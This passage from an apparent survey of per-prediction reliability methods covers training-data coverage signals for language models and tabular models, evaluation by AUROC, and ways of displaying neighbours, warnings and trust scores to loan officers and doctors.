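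A model's answer can depend on which name the question uses for a person. One model correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It got José García Castro's sport wrong under that name but right under his nickname, Pepillo II. Spelling changes mattered less than nicknames and abbreviations. In a preliminary test of the same model on another set of questions, 23.7% of the pairs had one right and one wrong answer. So even when a person has a high count, the model may not retrieve the fact from the name the user types.

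*LMEnt* (2025) counts mentions of people and things, which gives better counts than matching exact strings of letters. It still finds that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns or forgets during training. When a fact first appears in training may also matter.

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses counts to decide when a model should look something up. Before the model answers, the system checks how often the names in the question occur in the training text. If the average is below 1,000, it retrieves documents from Wikipedia. After each sentence, it checks whether the two names that the sentence connects ever occur there within 1,000 tokens of each other. If not, it retrieves documents and has the model write the sentence again.

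The second check is most informative when the count is zero, because the model has then probably never read the claim. A positive count is weak evidence that it has, since two names can occur together for many reasons. In one example, a model wrongly named Mario Camerini as the director of a film. Its internal uncertainty was low, but the film and the director never occurred together in the training text.

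On two sets of questions that require several steps, the system gave exactly the right answer 5 to 12 percentage points more often than the best alternative. With the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, for example, it got 41.7% of one set exactly right, compared with 29.7% for the best alternative. The alternatives included methods that rely on the model's own uncertainty. This is good evidence that counts are useful for deciding when to search, but only indirect evidence that they detect errors, because the result also depends on how well each system searches and rewrites.

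### Density inside a language model

The third kind of neighbour is a text that produces similar activity in the network. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to measure the Mahalanobis distance, also used in the loan example, between a text's embedding and the average embedding of a reference set.

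Mahalanobis distance has worked badly for generated text. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 signals on four tasks with three small models from 2023 (12 combinations). Mahalanobis distance and a variant of it were each among the five worst signals in 10 of the 12 combinations. The probability of the whole answer, which is far easier to calculate, was among the best on average.

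Agnimo and colleagues suggest that this is because a made-up answer comes from the same model as a correct one and need not produce unusual activity inside it. A false birthplace in a fluent sentence produces much the same activity as a true one. Their reference set may also have contributed, because its 1,000 examples came from the same benchmark. The distance therefore measured how unusual an answer was for that benchmark, not how much of the model's training data covered the subject. This test doesn't show that coverage of the real training data is irrelevant.

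*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that earlier density scores did poorly on generated text. It proposes calculating a distance for each token at each layer and training a second model to predict errors from these distances. Training the second model requires answers already marked as right or wrong, so the distance becomes one input to an error detector and no longer measures coverage by itself.

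### When the training data are secret

The searches for words and facts require the training text, which most companies do not publish. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace could work for any language model, but only if the provider has access to the full training data and runs the search. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot can't check how many documents on a subject its training text contained. Usually they can't calculate density either, because the provider doesn't release the model's internal activity.

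When a model's training data is undisclosed, a public body of text can stand in for it, since companies collect much of their data from the same web pages. Min and colleagues used OLMo's training text to decide when other companies' models should look something up. Compared with the best alternative, the share of exact answers was 14.1 points higher for Qwen2.5, an open model whose training data is undisclosed, and 8.7 points higher for a version of GPT-5, each on one of the question sets.

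Public text is likely to work best as a substitute for the training data when checking facts that many websites repeat. A company may also have trained its model on licensed books, private records or newer pages, and a count of zero in the public text doesn't show whether those sources contained the fact. Searches of public collections can have gaps too. Zhang and colleagues had to exclude books from their search of the RedPajama text for copyright reasons, so their counts could miss a sentence from a novel that was in the model's training data.

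## Which signals find wrong predictions in tests?

A reliability signal is useful if the predictions it marks as doubtful are wrong more often than the others. To test this, researchers take cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on. They use the signal to rank the model's predictions from most to least reliable, then check whether the wrong ones are mostly near the bottom.

### Ranking ten predictions

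Suppose a lender ranks ten predictions by the number of similar past loans and later learns that only those ranked 4, 8 and 10 were wrong.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. The seven right and three wrong predictions here make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. Three right predictions rank above the wrong one at rank 4, six above the one at rank 8, and all seven above the one at rank 10. The signal therefore orders 16 of the 21 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 76%.

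The lender can also check how accuracy changes as staff set aside the lowest-ranked predictions:

| Predictions kept | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 70% | 78% | 86% | 80% | 100% |

With a useless signal, accuracy would stay near 70% on average, however many predictions the lender set aside. A perfect signal would raise accuracy to 100% when the lender kept seven predictions. Accuracy falls when the lender goes from keeping seven predictions to keeping five, because it sets aside two right predictions and still keeps the wrong one at rank 4.

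If staff can check three applications in ten by hand, the table shows how accurate the model is on the other seven. But these figures depend on the model as well as the signal. If a model is right 99% of the time, about 99% of the predictions kept will be right even if the ranking is random. A fair comparison of signals therefore uses the same model and the same test cases. If those cases all resemble the training data, the test cannot show whether a coverage measure finds errors on unusual cases.

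### Five signals on one hospital's records

Correia, Paredes and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability*, compared five signals in this way. They used 4,412 records of patients' blood-test results, age and sex from a private hospital in Indonesia. A logistic regression predicted whether each patient received in-patient or out-patient care, and was right for 73% of test patients. They repeated the comparison with ten random splits into 3,970 training and 442 test patients.

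Two of the signals come from clustering, which divides the training patients into dense groups. A new patient's score depends on the size of the group they fall into and is zero outside every group. The other three use individual neighbours:

- **Supporting neighbours:** the number of training patients within a fixed distance who belong to the predicted class. Nine or more give the maximum score of 1.
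- **Weighted support:** the average weight of the nearest neighbours that support the prediction, minus the average weight of those that oppose it. Closer neighbours weigh more.
- **Density and local fit:** the product of three numbers, which are the count of close neighbours (with nine again giving 1), the share of them whose outcome matches the prediction, and the share for whom the model makes the same prediction.

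If a patient has 30 close neighbours and only nine of them support the prediction, the second kind of count still gives 1, while the product gives at most 0.3.

The table pools the published averages for the two classes. The AUROC values are rough estimates from the same averages.

| Signal | Errors, scores up to 0.1 | Errors, scores above 0.9 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtractive clustering | 29% | 23% | 51% |
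| DBSCAN clustering | 29% | 26% | 51% |
| Supporting neighbours | 39% | 20% | 61% |
| Weighted support | 37% | no cases | 63% |
| Density and local fit | 43% | 8% | 64% |

The clustering methods hardly did better than guessing. In one run, DBSCAN left 2,136 of the 3,970 training patients outside every group, and each of its five largest groups contained both in-patients and out-patients. Membership of a large group was therefore weak evidence of whether similar patients had the predicted outcome.

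Weighted support ranks the predictions almost as well as the combination of density and local fit, which Correia and colleagues conclude is best because its scores spread evenly and its errors fall steadily as the score rises. Weighted support looks too strict when researchers compare fixed score intervals, because its scores rarely exceed 0.5. About 82 test patients per run scored above 0.3 on weighted support, and the model was wrong for 11% of them. About 70 scored above 0.8 on the combination, and the model was wrong for 13% of them. A hospital that set its own threshold would notice little difference between the two.

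The comparison with the model's own confidence is less complete. Correia and colleagues report error rates of about 20% for one class and 33% for the other when the model's probability was above 0.9, compared with 8% and 0% in the combined score's top interval. These intervals may contain different numbers of patients, so the figures don't show whether the combined score or the model's confidence ranks errors better. The 0% is also based on only about one patient per run.

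The combined method comes from an earlier study at Coimbra of survival after a heart attack, where only 2% of predictions with scores above 0.8 were wrong. That figure also depends on the heart model's overall error rate, so the signal did not necessarily work better there.

### Checking reliability without the training records

A hospital needs the training records each time it uses one of these methods on a new patient. The same is true of the method that *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction* (Nicora, Rios and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates on simulated data and on predictions of death in intensive care. Its density check compares the new patient with training patients at the boundary of each feature and calculates the share of features on which the new patient falls outside that boundary. Like other range checks, this can miss an unusual combination of ordinary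 values. The local fit check measures the model's accuracy on similar training patients.

Nicora and colleagues also describe an older check that adds the new case to the training data, retrains the model and compares the predicted probabilities before and after. A large change means the case contained information the model lacked. This check is often impractical because every new prediction requires retraining.

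Some of the same researchers built RelAI to avoid sharing the training records. Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how it works:

1. Train an autoencoder on the training cases. A new case fails the density check if the average squared difference between its features and their reconstruction exceeds a threshold.
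2. Create many artificial cases by adding random noise to the training cases.
3. Find the $k$ nearest training cases to each artificial case. Label it "reliable" if the model's accuracy on those neighbours reaches a second threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise.
4. Train another model, the proxy, to predict this label from the features. Its output for a new case is the local fit check.

A hospital then needs only the autoencoder and the proxy. Suppose $k$ is 10 and the threshold is 85%. An artificial case is labelled "reliable" if the model classified nine of its neighbours correctly, but "unreliable" if it classified only eight correctly.

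For one test, Peracchio and colleagues generated 6,000 artificial cases with two features and two classes, using 800 for training and 300 to set the thresholds. The test cases included a cluster far from the training data, to test the density check, and a region where the classes overlap, to test the local fit check. In the published version, *RelAI*, Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2025) report that RelAI identified unreliable predictions better than alternative methods on artificial data. On a model that predicts outcomes for patients with multiple sclerosis, the predictions that RelAI rated reliable were also more accurate.

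The artificial test is fairly easy because the data contain exactly the two faults the method is designed to detect. The clinical result is more relevant, but the proxy learns from training errors, which can be misleadingly low. Labels based on held-out predictions would avoid this.

The privacy benefit also needs checking, because Peracchio and colleagues cite evidence that very large autoencoders can store their training cases. A hospital that shares an autoencoder would need to make sure that nobody can recover patient records from it.

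### Scarce neighbours and mixed outcomes

Shahbazi and Asudeh (2024), in *Reliability evaluation of individual predictions*, combine the scarcity of similar cases with the variation in their outcomes. For each training case, they find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. They then do the same for the new case and calculate $r$, the share of training cases whose distance is no larger. The scarcity component is

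$$P_o = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $1-\mu$ is the assumed share of outliers in the training data, and $\sigma$ expresses doubt about that share. If the new case is more isolated than 90% of the training cases, $\mu$ is 0.8 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, then $P_o$ is 0.84.

With two classes, the second component is the entropy of the neighbours' outcomes, where $p$ is the share that belong to one class:

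$$P_u = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 if all the neighbours had the same outcome and 1 if they split evenly. One dissenting neighbour in ten already gives 0.47. The two components form a strong and a weak warning:

$$\text{strong}=P_oP_u,\qquad \text{weak}=P_o+P_u-P_oP_u .$$

With values of 0.84 and 0.47, the strong warning is 0.39 and the weak one is 0.92. One problem is enough to make the weak warning high, but the strong warning is high only when both are present.

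Neither component uses the model's prediction, so a lender can calculate the warnings before choosing a model. But the warnings therefore cannot detect a conflict between the prediction and the neighbours. Applicant C's three nearest past loans all defaulted, so with $k=3$ the entropy is zero, even though the model predicts repayment. For models that predict a number, the second component uses the spread of the neighbours' outcomes, as CONFIVE does.

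Shahbazi and Asudeh tested the warnings on seven real data sets and 60 artificial ones. Because outliers are rare, they removed them from most of the real training samples and added them to the test sets. This made the pattern easier to measure but exaggerated how often a user would encounter outliers. Results were similar when they left the outliers in the training data.

In census data used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, accuracy had a correlation of −0.88 with both warnings. In data on road altitude, house prices and diamond prices, the warnings' correlations with squared error ranged from 0.70 to 0.91.

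These correlations compare averages for groups of cases with similar warning levels, not individual cases, which can make a weak signal look very strong. Suppose ten equally large groups have error rates of 10%, 11%, 12% and so on up to 19%. The correlation between warning level and error rate is exactly 1, but the AUROC is only 57%, so the warning level separates wrong predictions from right ones only slightly better than chance. The census result therefore shows that average accuracy falls as the warning rises, but it doesn't show how well a user could pick out individual errors.

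Shahbazi and Asudeh also compare their warnings with other methods on an artificial data set with three classes. For one point far from the training data, the model still gives one class a high probability and conformal prediction always returns a single class, while the weak warning is high. Counting errors across a test set would show which method ranks errors better.

### A trust score fitted to past errors

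Developers can train a second model to predict the first model's error from several signals instead of choosing a formula. *Improving Reliability Estimation for Individual Numeric Predictions*, by Adomavicius and Wang, proposed estimated absolute error as a reliability signal, partly because decision makers can interpret it easily. For example, a lender can understand an expected error of three days more easily than a score of 1.8.

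Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, used this approach for nitrogen-oxide emissions. They had operating data from 57 turbines but emissions measurements from only one. Siemens Energy partly funded the work. For each prediction, they calculated four signals:

- the Mahalanobis distance from the training data in the network's embedding space
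- the network's estimate of its total uncertainty
- the disagreement within an ensemble
- a confidence value that the network had learned from its own errors

A second model predicted the absolute error from these signals, and this prediction was converted to a trust score from 0 to 100. A report for each prediction also lists reasons for low trust and the number of features outside the training range.

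On the measured turbine, the average error was 0.202 for all predictions, 0.117 for the half with the highest learned confidence and 0.070 for the top tenth. This is encouraging, but the ranking uses only one of the four signals, so it does not show that combining them helped.

The test of the trust score itself is much thinner:

| Trust level | Predictions, measured turbine | Average error | Predictions, other turbines |
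|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,401 | 0.22 | 111,652 |
| Medium | 68 | 0.77 | 128,825 |
| Low | 4 | 1.11 | 9,346 |

Errors rise as trust falls, but the low-trust average is based on only four predictions. Setting aside all 72 medium- and low-trust predictions would reduce the average error by only about 3%, because they make up 1% of all predictions.

On the other 56 turbines, more than half of the predictions have medium or low trust. These ratings could be appropriate for unfamiliar conditions, but without emissions measurements nobody can check whether those predictions are worse. Potts and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests on more turbines with emissions measurements. The relationship between signals and errors may also differ from one turbine to another. For instance, a sensor fault common on other turbines could cause large errors without raising any of the four signals.

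### A safety map for energy-storage materials

In *Reliable machine learning deployment across domains in electrochemical energy storage materials*, Enninful and Khan (2026) keep two signals separate. They study porous materials for supercapacitors, which store electrical charge. A network trained earlier turns each material's measurements into an embedding. The reference data contain 122 measured carbons and 120 metal-organic frameworks (18 measured and 102 simulated).

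The map uses a material's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours and how much its embedding changes when parts of the network are switched off at random. Enninful and Khan set a limit for each measure at the 90th percentile of the reference materials. A material is labelled "safe" if it is within both limits, "caution" if it exceeds one, and "unsafe" if it exceeds both. These limits label at least about 80% of the reference materials "safe", whether or not the predictions for them are accurate.

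The main check compares the capacitance (the charge stored at a given voltage) of neighbouring materials. The difference in capacitance tended to grow with the distance between materials, especially for the measured ones. This check shows whether the embedding places similar materials together, but it doesn't measure prediction error. In a supplementary check that left out one material at a time, the signals were linked to worse predictions.

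The study also found materials with close neighbours and moderate uncertainty but widely differing capacitances. The map alone may not show this problem because it does not use the neighbours' capacitances. Large differences in capacitance between close neighbours can mean that the embedding leaves out something important. Enninful and Khan warn that the signals become less informative if key physical properties are missing from the data.

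### Errors that remain hidden

Even a combination of all these signals has blind spots, because they come from recorded features, past outcomes and models trained on them.

The relation between features and outcome can change after training. Suppose 200 past borrowers closely resemble a new applicant and 180 of them repaid. Then the town's largest employer closes, and the default rate among such borrowers rises from 10% to 40%. The model still predicts repayment. The applicant still has 200 close neighbours in the training data, 90% of whom repaid, and the measured local error is still 10%. Retraining on resamples of the old loans gives much the same prediction. Only outcomes from after the closure, or outside knowledge of it, can reveal the problem.

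An unrecorded cause can produce errors even when nothing has changed. Suppose a model predicts that patients with certain blood-test results will recover, but a drug the hospital does not record makes recovery unlikely. If half of the similar past patients took the drug, their outcomes vary and the local error is high. If only two in 100 took it, nearly all of them recovered, and the prediction for the next patient on the drug looks very reliable. The signals can detect an unrecorded cause only when it affected many of the similar past cases.

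Systematically wrong labels are harder still, because the test labels can be wrong in the same way. Suppose 20 of 100 similar patients have a disease, but doctors diagnosed only eight. The other 12 appear in the records as healthy. A model that predicts "healthy" for all 100 is wrong about 20 patients, but the test counts only eight errors. If a signal correctly flagged the predictions for the 12 missed patients as doubtful, the test would count those flags as false alarms. A second diagnosis for a random sample of patients would help, provided it doesn't repeat the same mistake.

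### Correct predictions that look doubtful

The opposite error is a warning on a correct prediction. In an example by Shahbazi and Asudeh, two points lie far from the training data, and each has neighbours that all support the model's prediction. The prediction is wrong for one point and right for the other. The weak warning is high for both because nothing in the training data separates the two cases. Such a warning is reasonable, but if it delays a decision, the delay still harms the person whose prediction was correct.

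People from groups with few training records are more likely to be in this position. The following figures are invented, but they show how large the difference can be:

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 |
| Correct predictions | 810 | 85 |
| Warnings | 45 | 60 |
| Warnings on correct predictions | 36 | 48 |
| Share of correct predictions with a warning | 4% | 56% |

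In both groups, one in five predictions with a warning is wrong, but the signal does not treat the groups alike. Among applicants with correct predictions, those from the small group are about 13 times as likely to get a warning as those from the other group.

In the multiple sclerosis study, RelAI's reliability ratings were associated with patients' sex, residence and eye symptoms, so such ratings can differ between groups of patients. The difference could come from false alarms or from a model that predicted some patients less well. To find out which, researchers would have to compare the share of correct predictions that received warnings in each group.

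The effect of a warning depends on what the lender does with it. Having a loan officer review every doubtful rejection can help applicants the lender would otherwise turn away, but holding up doubtful approvals delays loans to people who would repay. A less sensitive threshold for the small group would reduce these delays, but more of the wrong predictions for that group would go unflagged.

Rejecting every applicant who gets a warning is worse, because the lender never learns which of them would have repaid. The small group stays rare in the training data, and its future applicants get the same warnings.

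## How can this information be shown to users?

A loan officer who receives a prediction for applicant B can consider coverage and past errors only if the software displays them. The table compares five common ways to display them.

| Form | What the user can check | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | How this prediction ranks among others | Why the score is low |
| Warning | Whether a signal has crossed a limit | How close the case is to the limit |
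| List of similar past cases | Their features and outcomes | How many other similar cases exist |
| New case marked on each feature's distribution | Which values are rare or out of range | Unusual combinations of ordinary values |
| Map with unsupported areas masked | Whether a place is inside the covered area | Differences in reliability within that area |

The choice of display makes a large difference for B. B's trust score of 1.8 would not raise an alarm, and a warning set to appear below 1 would not be shown. Without distances, a list of the five nearest past loans, all of them defaults, would look like strong support for the prediction, even though four of those loans are more than four units away. Plots of the two features' distributions would show B's debt at the upper end and its two late payments close to the average. A map that masks everything outside the area of applicability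 would leave B unmasked. A list with distances would show the officer that only one past loan is close to B, which the score, the warning and the map would not.

### A score and a plot that explains it

RETRO-VIZ pairs a score with a plot. It is a method that de Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021), in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, developed for models that predict a number. They worked with a large retailer that wanted to know when to trust sales forecasts. The score works as follows:

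1. Remove the tenth of the training cases on which the model made its largest errors. The rest form the reference set.
2. If there are more than 15 features, train a small neural network to predict the outcome, and replace the features with ten numbers from its second-to-last layer.
3. Find the $K$ reference cases nearest to the new case. Their average distance from it is $d_1$.
4. Calculate the gap between the prediction $\hat y$ and the neighbours' average outcome:

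$$d_2 = \left| \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k - \hat y \right| .$$

5. Combine the two, by default with $\beta = 0.5$:

$$R = -\big(\beta\, d_1 + (1-\beta)\, d_2\big) .$$

Before rescaling, a score near zero is good. An optional last step rescales the scores so that the worst training case gets 0 and the best gets 1. Any new case worse than the worst training case also gets 0, however much worse it is.

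Users cannot tell from the score alone what is wrong. $R$ is −0.5 when $d_1$ is 0.8 and $d_2$ is 0.2, and also when the two values are swapped. In the first case the store is unlike the others, and in the second the forecast disagrees with similar stores. The formula also adds a distance between features to a difference in sales, so the result depends on the units of both.

The plot separates the two problems. It has one vertical axis for each feature and one for sales, and a line for each store crosses every axis at that store's value. The new store is red and its neighbours are blue. In one example with a score of 0.091, the red line is far above the blue ones on floor area and advertising, although the predicted sales are similar to the neighbours'. Someone who knows the business can conclude that a much larger store will probably sell more than the model predicts. In another example,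 with a score of 0.120, the features match but the predicted sales are far higher than the neighbours' actual sales.

The plot becomes crowded with more than about ten features, so someone has to choose which ones to show. It also leaves out the model's errors on the neighbours, and the first step has already removed the cases with the largest errors.

De Bie and colleagues tested the score on 13 data sets with nine models each. It correlated negatively with the size of the error in all 117 combinations, with an average correlation of −0.56. For most data sets, they created unfamiliar cases by pushing important features beyond their normal range, and such cases are easy to detect with a distance. On the three data sets with a more natural shift, the average correlation across five models ranged from −0.34, for models trained on white wines and tested on red ones, to −0.55, for store sales.

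They then showed the plots, without scores, to 41 data scientists and analysts at the company. For each of three pairs of plots, 93% to 98% of participants picked the prediction with the better score. Asked to explain single plots in their own words, 83% recognised that a store was unlike the training data, and 68% noticed that a forecast conflicted with similar stores' sales. Participants can therefore read the plot, but the study did not test whether it helps users find errors, because answers were judged against the scores rather than the accuracy of the forecasts.

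Users may also read too much into the plot. De Bie and colleagues distinguish a prediction that fits the training data from a correct one, yet 63% of participants agreed that the plot showed how accurate the prediction was. Only 34% agreed that it contained everything they needed to judge a prediction.

### Similar heartbeats for doctors

Doctors can compare heartbeats more easily than numerical distances. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) presents an interface for a network that sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram into four classes, one normal and three abnormal. The network classified 98.3% of test beats correctly, but only about 70% of those in the two rarest classes.

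For each new beat, the interface finds the 50 training beats with the most similar embeddings, taken from the network's last hidden layer. It shows them in three ways:

- A bar chart counts the neighbours in each class.
- A row of 50 dots, coloured by class, runs from the most to the least similar.
- The signals of any dots the user selects appear on top of one another. If the beats are alike, they look like a single curve, and if not, the plot looks noisy.

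The dots show only the order of the neighbours. Suresh and colleagues decided against showing distances because doctors have no intuition for distances between embeddings and the dots often overlapped. As a result, 50 distant neighbours look the same as 50 close ones in the row of dots. The overlaid signals partly compensate, because the doctor can see whether the neighbours resemble the new beat.

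An editor lets the doctor stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the beat. A new row then shows the edited beat's neighbours, with lines linking those that appear in both rows. One participant thought the network had classified a beat as abnormal because it was narrow, and predicted that stretching it would produce normal neighbours. It did, and the participant became more confident in the classification. Although the edit was a good test of what the network reacts to, it didn't show whether the classification was right. An edited beat may also not resemble any real heartbeat, a problem shared by LIME's artificial inputs.

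Eleven physicians and three medical students thought aloud while using, in random order, the neighbours display and a comparison display that showed the predicted probability and LIME highlights. They then used the neighbours display with the editor. Each version included 12 beats, four of them wrongly classified. The table shows how often participants agreed with the model.

| Prediction | LIME highlights | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
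|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With the highlights, participants accepted wrong predictions slightly more often than right ones. Seven of the 14 first leaned towards the correct class, then persuaded themselves to agree with the model. With neighbours, participants often asked for more information instead of agreeing. The difference between highlights and neighbours is large, but each figure for wrong predictions comes from only 56 judgements, and Suresh and colleagues report no test of whether the difference could be due to chance. Controlled experiments on reliance are better suited to testing this.

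Participants' comments help explain the numbers. All gave the prediction less weight when the overlaid signals varied a lot. One reached the correct answer by rejecting the majority class, because its members had a small wave that the new beat lacked. Neighbours that looked identical but had different labels also puzzled participants. The people who labelled the data had seen the beats before and after each one, which the network had not seen.

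The most important finding for a display of coverage is that when the neighbours looked nothing like the new beat, the doctors did not realise that the training data might contain few beats of that kind. One of the abnormal classes made up only 2.7% of the data. The doctors understood the problem as soon as the researchers explained it after the study. A neighbours display should show how common each class is in the training data, because even experts may not guess it.

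### Feature weights with added context

People who buy car insurance know neither the statistics nor the industry. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, designed an interface for them that starts from SHAP contributions to a predicted price. Each feature has a card with its value and its effect in euros. The researchers added three kinds of context:

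- an introduction to how the model calculates the price and how to read the cards
- a sentence on each card, written by an insurance expert, on why that feature can affect the price
- a separate card explaining that the model does not use the customer's gender

A second set of additions let users sort the cards in different ways and see the price for other values of a feature, such as another car model. Only one feature changed at a time, so the interface warned users that a car's other details depend on its model.

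Eighty non-experts each used one of four versions of the cards: plain, with context, with exploration, or with both. They answered 22 questions about the explanation and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6.

| Addition | Correct answers, with and without | Satisfaction, with and without |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 15.5 and 14.3 (p = 0.06) | 4.7 and 4.0 (p = 0.0003) |
| Exploration | 14.7 and 15.1 (no significant effect) | 4.5 and 4.1 (p = 0.03) |

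Context clearly made users more satisfied. They also answered about one more question correctly, but this gain just missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level, so it may be real and needs a larger study. Letting users explore raised satisfaction without improving understanding, which is a good reason not to judge a display by how much people like it.

None of this context concerns training-data coverage. The customer in the test scenario was a 43-year-old woman insuring a car that her 21-year-old daughter also drives. She could read why the model uses each feature, but not how many similar customers were in the data. The questions tested whether users understood the explanation and did not test whether they could recognise a bad price.

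Bove and colleagues also describe ViCE, a tool from 2020 that marks where a case lies on the distribution of each feature in the training data. The tool shows coverage one feature at a time, but its developers did not evaluate it.

### Describing the whole training set

In a study by Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (*EXMOS*, 2024), healthcare workers explored the data behind a model that predicts diabetes from eight measurements, using the records of 768 women. A data-density view shows each measurement's distribution, average and any extreme values. Users can hover over the graph to see how many patients had a given value. Other panels list oddities in the data and rate its overall quality as good, moderate or poor.

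These views show all the patients but do not mark where a new one falls. Adding a marker would be simple but could mislead. Several measurements in this data set are zero for unusually many patients, and some of those zeros probably stand for missing values. If a new patient had a recorded blood pressure of zero, the marker would fall on a tall bar and the patient would look well covered by the data. One participant noticed the zeros and suspected a fault in the system.

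EXMOS is meant to help experts improve a model by removing features or patients from the training data. Seventy healthcare workers tried this, each using a dashboard with either the data views, explanations of the model (such as which features matter most), or both. Of those with both, 89% raised the model's accuracy, and their final models were significantly more accurate than those of the other two groups. They also found the task more demanding. Understanding and trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

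The published success rates for the other two groups are 59.25% with the data views and 40% with the model explanations, but these figures fit the stated group sizes only if they are swapped. In any case, the difference in final accuracy between those groups was not significant. Participants could also retrain the model repeatedly and keep the best result, so some of the gains may be due to luck.

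Removing records from the training data can raise a model's accuracy but reduce its coverage. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of an expert who excludes patients over 80. If the model predicts badly for these patients, removing them may improve its average accuracy, but the next 85-year-old will have no similar cases in the training data. They recommend a warning when a change removes many records. In interviews with 30 other healthcare workers, 11 also wanted explanations for individual patients.

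Designers can also describe a training set in words. *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) does this through questions and answers for users without technical training, based on the datasheets that some researchers publish with their data. The questions fall under five headings: how the data were collected, whom they describe, their recommended uses, known problems and general information.

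Twenty-seven people read such descriptions for four imaginary systems, including one that recommends bail decisions and one that assesses university applications. Two of the descriptions revealed obvious problems, such as small or unbalanced samples. Participants trusted these two systems significantly less than the others, with median scores of 26.5 and 31 on a scale from 6 to 42. Some machine-learning experts worried that laypeople might not understand the descriptions, but the laypeople reported no difficulty understanding them.

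So the content of the explanations affects trust, though five participants trusted the systems more simply because someone had provided an explanation. All the evidence is self-reported, and the study had no group without explanations.

A description of the whole training set is the same for every applicant, so it cannot distinguish A from B. Two expert participants tried to relate it to a single case by looking up their own group. One reasoned that if only 1% of the records came from India, the model might not work for an Indian applicant. This is a sensible but rough warning sign. One per cent is ten people in a set of 1,000 and 1,000 in a set of 100,000, and Anik and Bunt's format does not show how many of them resemble the applicant in other ways.

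### How many neighbours, and similar to whom?

A display with a fixed number of neighbours includes remote cases when there are no close ones, as local error does. A short list is easy to read, but with five neighbours, one different outcome changes the share of defaults by 20 percentage points. It is safer to show only the cases within a tested distance, up to some maximum, and to state how many there are. For B, the list would contain one loan instead of five.

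The definition of similarity can come from the model or from the user. The rule for the nine loans uses only the sum of the two features, so it places the borrower with debt 5 and five late payments as close to B as the borrower with debt 9 and one late payment. A loan officer would probably disagree. The model's definition shows which cases the model treats as alike, and a strange neighbour can expose a fault. An expert's definition is better for finding relevant precedents.

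Designers can show both lists of neighbours so users can see where they differ. If they show only one, it should include the original features and a note on which measure was used to choose the neighbours. For instance, when there are more than 15 features, RETRO-VIZ plots the original features but chooses the nearest cases using ten numbers from a neural network, so a neighbour can look distant on the plot for no visible reason.

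### Where to set the warning

The right threshold for a warning depends on what the warning costs and what it prevents. Suppose a manual review costs €20, an undetected error costs €1,000, and the reviewer catches half of the errors. If $p$ is the chance that the prediction is wrong, a review saves €500 × $p$ on average. This exceeds the €20 cost of the review when $p$ is above 4%.

To decide when to show a warning, a lender has to measure how the error rate on held-out loans varies with the number of similar loans in the training data. Suppose the lender accepts an error rate of up to 4%. If predictions with fewer than three similar loans were wrong 12% of the time and the others 3%, the warning should appear when there are fewer than three. If the lender had too few reviewers to check every flagged prediction, it would have to raise the 4% limit and accept more errors.

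Users also need to know how often predictions without a warning are wrong. Suppose 500 of 10,000 predictions are wrong, and 1,000 predictions carry a warning, including 300 of the wrong ones. Of the 9,000 predictions without a warning, 200 are wrong, or about 2%. Showing that figure on the screen makes it harder to assume that a prediction without a warning must be correct. De Bie and colleagues suggest showing the RETRO-VIZ plot only when the score falls below a threshold. This saves users time, but they would never see the plots for wrong predictions that score above it.

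### Protecting the people in the records

A list of similar cases shows one customer or patient the data of others. The evaluated designs mostly avoided this problem because Suresh and colleagues used a public set of heartbeats, the EXMOS data are also public, and the neighbours in RETRO-VIZ were shops. A bank or hospital cannot show its own records as freely.

A rare combination of values can identify someone even after names are removed. People with rare combinations are also the most likely to appear as the only neighbour of an unusual case. If a colleague of the past borrower with debt 9 knows about the debt, the colleague can learn from B's display that the borrower defaulted.

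Exact distances can reveal a record even when it isn't shown. Suppose a user can edit the input and see the distance to the nearest past loan. The distance is 1.0 from (9,2), (8,1) and (9,0). Only (9,1) is at distance 1.0 from all three, so the user now knows that borrower's debt and number of late payments.

Designers can reduce the risk in several ways:

- Show full records only to staff who already have the right to see them.
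- Replace exact values and distances with broad ranges.
- Show outcomes only for groups of at least, say, five people.
- Limit how often a user can change the input.

All of these hide some detail, but a minimum group size barely weakens a coverage warning. "Fewer than five similar loans" protects the past borrower's privacy and still gives the main reason for caution. More is lost for applicant C, because the reviewer needs to know that the nearest past loan ended in default. A reviewer with access to the records could still check that outcome.

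### A sample display for applicant B

The following draft is for a loan officer who is allowed to see past loans. It counts a loan as similar if it is within 1.5 units, and warns if there are fewer than three similar loans. Both limits are for illustration, since there are only nine loans.

| Item | On the screen |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Default |
| Main reasons | Debt of 9 raises the predicted risk (+0.67). Two late payments lower it (−0.22). |
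| Similar past loans | One of nine: debt 9, one late payment, defaulted |
| Next nearest loan | More than four times as far away |
| Unusual combination | No past borrower with this much debt had more than one late payment. |
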